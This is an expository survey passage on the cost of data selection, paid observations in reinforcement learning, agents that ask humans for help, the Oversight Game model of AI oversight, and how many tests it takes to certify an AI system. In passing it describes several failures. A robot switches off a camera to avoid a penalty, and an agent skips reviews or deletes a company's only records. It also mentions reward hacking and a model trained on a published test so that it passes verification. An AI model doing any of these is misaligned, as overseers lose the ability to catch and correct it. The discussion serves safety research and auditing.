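- BM25 looks for examples that share words with a small sample from the target task.
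- Embed uses a small neural network to find examples with a similar meaning.
- Perplexity selection uses a language model to measure how predictable each example is.
- LESS estimates how training on each example would change the model, and whether that change would help with the target task.

The table uses their operation counts to compare the computation for selection with that for training once on the whole collection. Perplexity and LESS used a 7-billion-parameter model for scoring in every case.

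| Selection method | Training a 7-billion model | Training a 13-billion model | Training a 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Embed | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 33% | 17% | 3% |
| LESS | 176% | 94% | 16% |

Selecting data with LESS takes more compute than training the smallest model on the full dataset. LESS consistently gave the best results for a fixed amount of training data, so it would have ranked first in a comparison that ignored the compute used for selection. When Yin and Rush included that compute, BM25 and Embed were the better choices for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only for the 70-billion-parameter model. From curves fitted to the results, Yin and Rush estimate that perplexity selection becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about 5 times the size of the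 scoring model, and LESS when it is about 10 times the size.

A developer can also spread the computation for selection over several tasks, because most of the work for LESS doesn't depend on the task. With the 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best results for a given amount of computation when 10 tasks shared that work, and beat them when 20 did. It then used about 9% as much computation per task as a full training run. The exact break-even points are specific to these models and methods, and would change if estimating an example's effect took less computation.

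Active learning on unlabelled examples is more attractive when retraining takes less computation. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, combined active learning with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. On text classification with few labels, parameter-efficient fine-tuning consistently did better than fine-tuning the whole model, especially when active learning chose the examples. Jukić also developed a rule for when to stop training that doesn't need a separate set of labelled examples, which label counts often omit. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lowers T in the formula, but S hardly changes because the learner still has to run the full model over the pool.

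Preference data has an additional cost because a model has to write the responses before anyone can compare them. A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt is better, and developers use these labels to train language models to give responses that people prefer. Suppose selection halves the number of labels a developer needs, so each selected label replaces two random ones, and the learner generates 50 pairs for every pair it selects. At 500 tokens per response and $1 per million tokens, generating the pairs adds 5 cents to the cost of each selected label.

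If a person charges $2 per comparison, the selected label costs $2.05 and the two random ones cost about $4. If another AI system makes the comparison for 0.1 cents, the selected label costs 5.1 cents and the two random ones cost 0.4 cents, including the cost of generating them. Selection then costs about 13 times as much as random sampling, even though it still halves the number of labels.

### When selection pays

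Active learning is most likely to be worthwhile when a label requires an expert or a laboratory test, when scoring and retraining cost little by comparison, and when the developer will keep using the model that chose the data. A laboratory that spends $500 on each test and fits a simple curve to the results should choose its tests carefully. A company that pays a cent per label and replaces its model every few months should usually sample at random, or use a filter that needs as little compute as BM25.

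The hard cases are in between, because the developer doesn't know beforehand how many labels active learning would save. The developer could find out by also buying a random sample and comparing the results, but in the digits example that would mean paying for the 4,020 random labels that active learning was supposed to save. A smaller trial is cheaper but less informative, since Lowell and colleagues found that an early advantage didn't always last. The developer therefore has to rely on results from similar tasks, which are useful only if they include the annotators' hours and the computation as well as the number of labels.

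## Agents that pay to see the state, learn the reward or ask a person

Unlike a learner that buys labels and can finish learning before anyone uses its rule, an agent in the middle of a task has to act while it learns. An observation therefore helps only if the agent still has time to act on the result. Reinforcement learning is the study of such agents. Its usual model, the Markov decision process, runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment produces a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The agent looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected return, which is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step it takes to arrive.

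In the standard model, the agent sees every state and reward for free. If observations have a cost, it has to decide when to observe as well as what to do.

### Paying to see the state

Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, let the agent choose, along with each action, whether to measure the state that follows. The agent tries to maximise the costed return,

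E[ Σ γᵗ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(mₜ)) ]

where R is the reward and C(mₜ) is the price of a measurement if the agent makes one at step t, and zero otherwise. If it doesn't measure, it carries on from its own estimate of the state, although the reward still depends on the true one.

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state and updates an entry after every step. Here, each action has two entries, one with a measurement and one without. The agent also counts which states have followed each action and bases its estimates on those counts. The entries with a measurement start slightly higher, so the agent measures a lot at first. Each measurement then lowers its entry by the price, and the entry without a measurement eventually becomes the higher one.

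In one test, the agent moved along a chain of 11 positions to a goal with a reward of 1, and each measurement subtracted 0.05 from that reward. Measuring at all ten steps of the shortest route would have halved the reward. In fewer than 30 attempts, the agent learned to replace every measurement with its own estimate.

The actions in that test always had the same effect, so one look at the result of each was enough. If each move had a 10% chance of going the wrong way, the chance that every move had gone as planned would fall to 59% after five unobserved steps and 35% after ten. On a slippery version of Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in the ice, the researchers had to start the measuring entries at 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal. The agent began to rely less on measurements only after about 1,000 attempts.

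Bellinger and colleagues report that measuring less did no harm to the learned policy, but on the non-slippery Frozen Lake their agent took more steps than ordinary Q-learning. By the end of training, it averaged 18.5 steps and 10.5 measurements per attempt, while Q-learning averaged 14.0 steps and measured at each one. If these averages describe successful trips, the agent lost more by arriving later than it saved by measuring less. At the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a reward that arrives 4.5 steps later is worth about 38% less, while the saving on measurements was only 0.035.

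Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, work out when an agent should look if it already knows how the environment behaves. They assume that it can't change its action until it next looks, which suits a doctor who adjusts a prescription only at a check-up. The agent's position then depends on the last state it saw (x), the action it chose then (a) and the number of steps since (n). The value of that position is

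V(x, a, n) = max{ r(x, a, n) + γ·V(x, a, n + 1), E[V\*(s)] − c }

The left-hand option is to wait, which earns the expected reward r and adds one step to the time since the agent last observed the state. The other option is to pay c, see the current state s and choose the best action for it, which is worth V\*(s).

Suppose a treatment is worth 10 for every month it works. A test lets the doctor restore the treatment if it has stopped working, so it always works in the month after a test. Each month after that, it has a 10% chance of stopping. Ignoring discounting, the best interval between tests is two months if a test costs 2 and eight months if it costs 20. If a test costs 100 or more, repeated testing costs more than it gains at any interval.

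In this model, the rewards between looks count towards the total, but the agent doesn't see them. The 2020 agent did see them, so it learned something about the state without looking. A reward of 1 on Frozen Lake, for example, shows that the agent has reached the goal. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that most earlier methods assume the reward is available, and argue that an agent that hasn't measured can't know it. Their agent chooses an action and how many times to repeat it before looking. When balancing a pole on a cart, it settled on three repetitions, and so made about 70 decisions in 200 steps.

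### Paying to see the reward

Sometimes the state is easy to see but the reward is expensive to measure. In a clinical trial, the reward is the patient's outcome, which may require costly tests. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that earns a reward at every step but must pay a query cost to see it.

The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each arm has an unknown average reward, and the agent pulls one arm per round. Suppose the agent knows that one arm's average is 0.5, and that another's is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.3. The uncertain arm's expected reward is 0.45, so without more information the agent should pull the known one. Learning the uncertain arm's true average would gain the agent 0.1 per round half of the time, or 0.05 per round on average. That is worth 50 over 1,000 rounds but only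 5 over 100. If it takes 20 queries to learn the average, they are worth making at a cost of up to 2.50 each with 1,000 rounds left, or 0.25 each with 100 left.

Those prices are slightly too high, because the agent has to spend 20 rounds on an arm that averages 0.45, which leaves fewer rounds to use the answer. Correcting for both effects lowers the limits to 2.40 and 0.15.

Like the overseer in the earlier example, an agent that values queries one at a time would never start. If every reward is either 0 or 1, a first result of 1 raises the uncertain arm's expected reward only to 0.5, the same as the known arm's. The agent therefore has to value whole sequences of queries.

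An exact calculation has to cover every combination of results the agent might see. With K arms that pay 0 or 1 and n rounds, the number of combinations grows like n²ᴷ. That is about 10⁸ for two arms and 100 rounds, and about 10⁴⁸ for six arms and 10,000 rounds, the size of one of the tests by Krueger and colleagues.

The usual shortcuts for bandits don't help either. Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best. But pulling an arm and paying to see the result is always worse, by the query cost, than pulling the same arm without looking, so it is never the best action and Thompson sampling never chooses it. Another shortcut scores each arm separately, but the right choice between two arms can depend on a third.

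The problem is simpler when the agent knows how many rounds there are, because it should then make all its queries in the early rounds and stop for good. If it skips a query, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use it, so a query that wasn't worth making before can't become worth making later.

Krueger and colleagues use this in what they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best. It pays for a query only if

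c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the best arm now)

where c is the query cost and α is a setting near which performance changes little. Regret is the reward the agent loses compared with always pulling the best arm, plus whatever it spends on queries. In the example with 1,000 rounds, the expected regret from committing to the known arm is 50. If m is 20 and α is 1, the agent queries as long as the price is below 2.50.

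In simulations with query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best of the other methods, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. Two of the other methods ignored the query cost, so they sometimes did badly.

### Why paid bandits are harder

Paying to see rewards makes the regret grow faster with the number of rounds, n. If two arms differ by a small gap Δ, an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better. In an ordinary bandit, each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ in finding out. If each observation costs c, finding out costs about c/Δ². The agent can instead choose not to find out, but it may then lose Δ in every round, or Δn in total.

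Regret is largest at the gap where the two losses are equal. There it is on the order of n^(1/2) in the ordinary bandit and c^(1/3)·n^(2/3) with paid observations. Over a million rounds at a price of 1, ignoring constants, paying for observations raises the regret from 1,000 to 10,000.

Yevgeny Seldin, Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved a more general version in 2014. Their rewards can change in any way from round to round, even if an opponent picks them, and the learner can pay to see any number of the N arms in each round. Over T rounds, their algorithm's regret is at most on the order of

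(cN ln N)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + (T ln N)^(1/2)

They also showed that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. When observations are free, only the second term remains. Otherwise, the first term dominates in a long enough game, although an eightfold increase in c only doubles it.

### Which rewards are worth knowing

In a task with many states, an agent can save queries by working out which rewards could affect its decisions. Krueger and colleagues give the example of chess, where learning the reward for the starting position is useless because every game begins there. They tested this idea with a path of ten states shaped like a long Y, in which only the two states at the ends of the fork were worth querying. Agents that estimated the value of each state's reward separately did best on this task. On a plain chain of states, the same agents queried too much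 and did worse than agents that queried every state equally often. At the higher query cost, an agent that never queried did very well on the chain.

Without querying any rewards, the agent can also see how its actions change the state. It may therefore do best to explore first and start querying once it knows which states it can reach.

All these models let the agent see any reward if it pays. In 2024 Simone Parisi, Montaser Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduced monitored Markov decision processes, in which some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. The model adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states and determines whether the agent sees each reward. A household robot, for example, might get feedback only when its owner is home or when it has switched on a camera. Using the monitor can have a cost, which is subtracted from the agent's total reward. That total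 still includes the rewards the agent doesn't see.

A missing reward is therefore different from a reward of zero. If the robot treated them as the same, it could avoid a 10-point penalty for breaking a plate by switching the camera off, but the plate would still be broken. If a reward is permanently hidden, the agent can't learn whether it is high or low. It can rely on prior knowledge or assume the worst, but it can't find the best policy from experience alone.

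### When the query goes to a person

A person may be the only source of information about the reward. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study a bandit in which each arm produces one of two outcomes, and a person's preferences determine how good each outcome is. The agent sees the outcomes but never the reward. It can ask about the person's preferences for any arm, and each question costs 1.

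They prove that asking at fixed intervals makes regret grow in proportion to time. If each question adds 1 to the regret, an agent that asks once every 100 steps adds 10,000 over a million steps, mostly from questions asked long after the answers have stopped changing its choices. Asking only during a fixed period at the start also fails in the long run. If that period leaves a 1% chance of settling on an arm that is worse by 0.1 per step, the expected loss is 1 over 1,000 steps but 1,000 over a million.

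This is consistent with the result that an agent should query for a while and then stop. That agent knows the number of rounds and uses what it has seen to decide when to stop, whereas the fixed period stays the same however long the task lasts. Jeon and Van Roy recommend information-directed sampling, which weighs the reward an action is expected to give up against the information it should provide. Its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

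Practical systems often use simpler rules. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube and let it ask for help only when its progress stalled or reversed. After training, the arm succeeded every time, compared with 61% of the time when it was trained without help. Asking at every opportunity also led to success every time, but took about twice as many queries. Asking at random moments worked just as well as asking when progress stalled or reversed, and used slightly fewer queries. The researchers attribute this to the task being so easy that help was useful at almost any moment. A program stood in for the human, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to the requests.

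Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, study classification, where each case is separate and asking about one doesn't affect the next. They train a standard model that works alone and an enriched model that also uses an expert's input. If the system can consult the expert on at most a share β of cases, it should do so when

expected loss of standard model − expected loss of enriched model > τ

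where τ is set just high enough to stay within the budget. With 10,000 scans and 1,000 consultations, the system asks about the 1,000 scans on which the expert's input should reduce the loss most. These are not always the scans the standard model is least sure about, since the expert may be no help with some of them.

The expert gives input and the model makes the final decision, which can be much more accurate than having either decide alone. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions, and two yes-or-no facts together identify which. The model has one fact and the doctor has the other. Either of them alone is right half the time, and so is any system that has to pick one of them to decide. If the doctor gives the model the missing fact, the model is always right.

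Pugnana and colleagues tested their method on about 4,400 chest X-rays that several physicians had labelled. When the simulated expert said only whether the patient was healthy, the method did no better than handing over whole cases to the expert. When the expert instead gave the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about 5%. To achieve that gain, the system consulted the expert on 90% of cases, so it saved the expert little time.

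### The Oversight Game

In these examples, the expert always answers. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats the human's attention as a choice too. An AI agent with a fixed policy proposes an action at each step. A separate control layer chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask the human, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
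|---|---|---|
| AI acts | proposal goes ahead | proposal goes ahead |
| AI asks | proposal goes ahead | human may replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can't step in unless the AI asks, so safety depends on the AI asking when it should. Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, whenever the AI gains by switching from asking to acting, the human is no worse off.

One condition is that the situation forms a Markov potential game. This means that a single shared function Φ tracks both players' incentives. Whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's expected return changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's return can then be written as Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's policy:

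V(AI) = Φ + U(human's policy)

V(human) = Φ + W(AI's policy)

The other condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that W doesn't fall when the AI acts instead of asking. It excludes people who benefit simply from being asked.

If the AI gains by acting instead of asking, Φ must have risen, because the human's policy hasn't changed and so U hasn't either. Since Φ has risen and W hasn't fallen, the human can't be worse off.

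A designer can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The result is then true almost by definition, since anything that benefits one player benefits the other equally. Overman and Bayati also consider rewards that differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a shared one at every step, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI stops asking in one state. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so even small differences in reward allow a substantial loss. A shared reward also doesn't settle what happens when the AI knows something relevant that the human doesn't.

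They prove that, if the players can avoid every unsafe action, some safe pair of policies uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the cost further without giving up safety. This doesn't guarantee that learning will find such a pair. Suppose the AI never asks and the human always trusts. Neither gains by changing alone, because an AI that starts asking incurs a cost for requests the human approves anyway, and a human who starts checking has no requests to review. The two can therefore get stuck there even when the AI's actions are dangerous.

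In the experiments, the players learned to cooperate. In one experiment, the AI had learned a route across a grid before lava appeared on it. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, and entering lava carried a penalty of 50. The human could recognise an unsafe move but not the best alternative, so they substituted a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. At the start, the AI asked and the human oversaw about half of the time, which probably helped because each often experienced the other's cooperation.

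The other experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant has to carry out an incomplete instruction, such as placing a trade without knowing the amount. On scenarios held back from training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. But a language model played the human, and oversaw 99.8% of risky points. A real reviewer might miss more, especially when tired.

### Asking before a catastrophe

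Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, so it can learn which actions are bad by trying them. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study how an agent that can't recover might avoid catastrophe by asking for help. The payoff in each round is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through them all.

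Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. They show that, in general, the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds. It can do better under further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a set that is simple enough to learn, as defined by measures such as the VC dimension. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations, with little loss when the situations are close. As the number of rounds grows, the share in which the agent asks then approaches zero, and so does its shortfall compared with the mentor.

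The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can be reckless too. The assumption about similar situations is also strong. An agent that has learned to delete temporary files may find a folder that looks almost the same but holds the only copy of a company's records. If its measure of similarity doesn't distinguish the two folders, it has no reason to ask the mentor before deleting the records.

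### Setting the price of a question

Designers can easily misjudge how strongly to discourage an agent from observing or asking. The 2023 agent that repeats its actions receives a bonus for every step on which it doesn't measure. Bellinger and colleagues warn that if the bonus is far too large relative to the task reward, the agent may never measure and fail at the task. If it is far too small, the agent may measure at every step and save nothing. In simple tasks such as balancing the pole, a bonus slightly above the ordinary reward worked well. For landing a spacecraft, where the rewards are more complicated, the bonus needed careful tuning.

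They also tested an earlier agent that decides at every step whether to look. It often stopped looking altogether near the end of an attempt, when it seemed likely to succeed. In the video game Pong, it generally lost the point if that prediction was wrong.

An agent that stops looking too early misses the evidence that could correct its estimates. The 2020 agent was tested with lower starting values for measurements in a version of the chain where moves sometimes went the wrong way. With the lowest setting, it relied on its estimates before they were accurate. It then got lost more often and needed more steps and more measurements on average.

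Setting the penalty for asking too low causes different problems. For the robot arm, the penalty was 0.05 per question and the total return was nearly 200, so the version that asked at every opportunity still had the highest return after penalties. Pugnana and colleagues found that a model trained with free access to an expert could become worse at working alone. Adding a penalty of 0.2 per consultation during training raised one version's accuracy by up to about 16% in tests where it could consult the expert on only 10% of cases. The same change slightly harmed another version, which had learned to use the expert's input and to work alone at the same time.

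The shared reward in the Oversight Game shows what the price does. If a review always prevents harm and doesn't affect later steps, the AI should ask when

chance of harm × loss from harm > cost of asking + cost of overseeing

In the lava grid, the agent loses 0.2 by asking and 50 if harm occurs, so it should ask when the chance of harm is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Now suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and the loss from harm is again 50. Of these actions, 9,000 have a 0.01% chance of harm, 900 have a 1% chance and 100 have a 20% chance.

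| Price of a review | Agent asks above this chance of harm | Reviews per day | Expected harmful actions let through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4% | 100 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 40% | 0 | 29.9 |

If a review takes two minutes, the requests made at the lowest price add up to 333 hours of work a day. A team with eight hours available can do 240 reviews. At a price of 0.2 it receives more than four times as many requests as it can handle, and at 2 it could handle 140 more than it receives. The right price for this team is 0.5, the value of reviewing an action with a 1% chance of harm, because the team gives up a review of that value when it spends two minutes on something else.

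The designer could instead set a budget of 240 reviews and let the agent ask about its riskiest actions, so the team would never receive too many requests. But if 400 actions each had a 20% chance of harm one day, the agent would let 160 through without review, and about 32 of those would cause harm. With a fixed price of 0.5, the agent would send all 400 to the team, which would have to find more reviewers or delay some actions.

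Neither method helps if the agent misjudges the risk. Suppose it thinks each of the 100 most dangerous actions has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, when the true chance is 20%. It then values a review of each at 0.05, so at a price of 0.2 it won't ask about any of them, and about 20 harmful actions a day will go ahead without review.

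## How many tests it takes to vouch for an AI system

An agent that underestimates its own risks won't request the reviews it needs, so an overseer has to find out how often it fails. The direct way is to run the agent many times and check the results. Even if every result is acceptable, the overseer still has to work out how high the failure rate could be.

### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share p of uses and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The overseer can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean record unlikely. If she counts a chance below 5% as unlikely, the limit is where

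(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, for example, the bound is 1%. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Reviewing them at a minute each takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A system used 10 million times a day could pass this test and still fail 10 times a day.

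Most of the cost comes from human review. At 500 tokens per answer and $1 per million tokens, generating 3 million answers costs $1,500. Paying people $30 an hour to review them, at one minute per answer, costs $1.5 million.

The test also rejects many systems that meet the standard. A system that fails once in two million uses has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a system would have to fail only about once in 60 million uses. If one failure occurs, the overseer needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim. She has to plan for this extension before testing starts, as in any sequential test. If she decides to extend the test only after seeing a failure, her chance of passing a system that fails once in a million uses rises from 5% to 7.6%.

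The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If she misses half of them, 3 million trials with no observed failures rule out only failure rates above one in 500,000. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents by multiplying measured failure rates by the number of queries, and repeats the calculation for three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest also adds gibberish.

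A test may have far fewer independent trials than total trials. That experiment collected 9,000 answers from each model, but from only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been acceptable, the failure rate on those prompts would be below about one in 3,000. But if each prompt either reliably causes failures or never does, the test contains only 90 independent trials, and the failure rate on new prompts could still be as high as 3.3%.

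### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined this problem for software that controls aircraft. The usual target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one computer, or 34 years for 10,000 computers running at once. Butler and Finelli concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates.

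They also considered running several separately written programs side by side. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one in a million. But programmers can make similar mistakes. Confirming that the failures are independent requires measuring how often both programs fail together, which again takes millions of tests.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. They argued that developers would need other kinds of evidence.

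An AI developer can run many copies of a model at once, so the trials themselves needn't take years. But a new version may fail in new ways, and trials of the old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two are alike. If testing each version from scratch took 25 person-years of review, a company that released six versions a year would need 150 full-time reviewers.

### Measuring a model's confidence

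The overseer could save reviewers' time by checking only the answers a model is unsure about. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, and measuring it also requires labeled answers.

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by a single author, gives a limit on how precisely anyone can measure calibration error from m randomly chosen test items. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, the uncertainty is at least

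(Lε/m)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate and L limits how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes.

The cube root comes from balancing two sources of error. The tester sorts the answers into B groups by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. Wide groups can hide variation of up to L/B, while narrow groups contain few answers, which adds noise of about (εB/m)^(1/2). At the best value of B, both errors equal (Lε/m)^(1/3), so halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with m = 14,042 items, an error rate ε of 16% and an L of 1.4 give an uncertainty of about 0.025.

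Wang concludes that better models are harder to audit. The formula supports this only if the tester wants more precision as the model improves, because the uncertainty shrinks as the error rate ε falls. To keep the uncertainty no larger than the error rate, the tester needs about L/ε² labels. With L equal to 1, that is 100 labels for an error rate of 10%, 10,000 for 1% and a million for 0.1%.

The paper also finds a detection limit near m·ε = 1. With fewer than 1/ε items, the tester expects less than one wrong answer, and Wang concludes that no method can detect miscalibration in that case. The limit is closely related to the rule of three. A model that is wrong on average once in 1,000 items has a 37% chance of making no errors on 1,000 items and a 5% chance of making none on 3,000.

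This conclusion is too broad, because the proof concerns a gap between confidence and accuracy that is about as large as the error rate. Suppose a model claims 60% confidence on every question and gets 100 right in a row. Those 100 answers are enough to show that it is underconfident, even if it is wrong only once in 1,000 questions. The limit matters more for overconfidence, which on average can't exceed the error rate.

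Wang argues that a tester who chooses items by the model's confidence level can reduce the uncertainty to about (ε/m)^(1/2). The tester spreads half her labels across many confidence levels to find where the model is overconfident and where it is underconfident. She then uses the rest to measure the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever its direction is clear. With 10,000 labels, an ε of 0.16 and an L of 2.5, the formulas give an uncertainty of 0.034 for items chosen at random and 0.004 for items chosen by confidence level.

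The proof appears to have a flaw. It relies on L to ensure that the direction can be unclear only over a narrow range of confidence levels, but L only limits how quickly the gap can change. The gap could still stay near zero at every level, as it does in a well-calibrated model. The method matched the predicted rate in tests on three language models, but their calibration errors were between 0.12 and 0.26, so the direction was probably easy to find. It is doubtful that the method would save as much on well-calibrated models, which are the ones an auditor would want to certify.

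### Evaluation without labels

Another of Wang's theorems covers testing without correct answers to compare with, including when one language model judges another. Wang concludes that such an evaluation provides no information about calibration, however capable the judge is.

The proof compares two situations in which the questions, the model's answers and its confidence are identical, but the correct answers differ. The model is perfectly calibrated in one and badly miscalibrated in the other. A method that never uses correct answers must give the same estimate in both, so it is wrong in at least one.

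This is a worst case, in which the questions give the judge no clue to the right answers. A judge who can multiply knows that 17 × 3 is 51, and so in effect supplies the label. The theorem applies to a judge with no knowledge of the subject. Most real judges know something, so they supply labels with some errors.

Those errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 answers wrong and the judge misjudges 5% of both the right and the wrong answers. The judge flags 95 wrong answers and 495 right ones. The tester can subtract the expected false alarms, but only if she knows the judge's error rate precisely. A change from 5% to 6% adds 99 false alarms, about as many as there are wrong answers. To measure that rate, she needs some labels she can trust.

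Wang also reports that a model's confidence usually had no statistically significant correlation with the size of its calibration gap. Several of these correlations are −0.5 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give. With so few points, the lack of significance is weak evidence that confidence is unrelated to the gap.

### Accuracy gains and a calibration floor

The preprint claims that typical improvements on 7 of 11 major benchmarks are too small to verify, based on a table that compares those improvements with values from the calibration formula. But these benchmarks normally measure accuracy, which is easier to estimate than calibration. The table also gives no source for the typical improvements.

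Wang gives a separate formula for accuracy, 2(ε(1 − ε)/n)^(1/2), where n is the number of questions. Applying it to four of the seven benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Questions | Middle of the "typical" range | Calibration floor | Accuracy floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, one subject | 250 | 0.035 | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.100 | 0.136 | 0.071 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
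| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.015 |

All four improvements, and those on the other three benchmarks, are below the calibration floor. Of the seven, only the improvement on a single MMLU subject is also below the accuracy floor. The accuracy formula describes the uncertainty in one model's score. If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the floor for the difference between them would be about 1.4 times as high, and the improvement on GPQA Diamond would be close to that floor.

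Wang also uses the accuracy formula to compare published scores for older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and finds a real difference in 77% of 64 comparisons. Small benchmarks still can't separate similar models, but the problem is much less widespread than the first table implies.

### Where to spend the tests

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems have to communicate before they agree on what the systems should do. In the model, N agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update. They have to agree on each of M objectives to within ε, with high probability. In the worst case, they need to exchange at least on the order of

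M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computation.

For two agents, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 27,000 bits, or only about 3 kilobytes, ignoring constants. It becomes a serious obstacle when the number of objectives or agents is very large. Nayebi concludes that developers should agree on a small set of values instead of trying to encode every human value.

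A higher bound applies if each bit of a message can change the agents' beliefs by only a limited factor, and the agents establish shared starting beliefs in a particular way:

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε))

D is the number of states a task can be in, and ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs start. With a million states and a ν of 0.1, Dν is 100,000, while log(1/ε) is only about 7. An AI system that reads files and uses software tools can encounter far more than a million states.

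Nayebi also considers agents with limited computation, which learn about one another's beliefs by sampling. If they disagree only about a very rare state, with probability ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover it. If the probability is one in a million, that is about a million samples, much as the rule of three would suggest. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable". The proof shows that samples can miss rare states, but not that every system will misbehave in them.

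Concentrating tests on safety-critical cases is more practical than trying to cover everything. Suppose an AI agent deletes files in one use out of 1,000, and the overseer wants destructive deletions to occur in fewer than one use in a million. She can test only uses that involve deletion, where the equivalent limit is one destructive deletion in 1,000. That takes 3,000 clean trials, or 50 hours of review instead of 25 years. The saving depends on knowing which uses are dangerous and how common they are. The 3,000 trials provide no evidence about whether the agent sends confidential files to the wrong person.

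### Passing a known set of tests

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a more general argument about untested cases. A verifier can inspect a system's behaviour on only finitely many of the infinitely many possible inputs. If it approves any system that behaves correctly on every input it inspects, it would approve a system that behaves correctly on those inputs and wrongly on all others. The argument extends to a system that changes over time, since every new version can be correct on the inspected inputs and wrong elsewhere, even if the verifier inspects more inputs at each stage.

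The proof constructs the failing system using advance knowledge of which inputs the verifier will inspect. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such a system is likely to arise by accident, but a developer could produce something like it by training a model on a published test.

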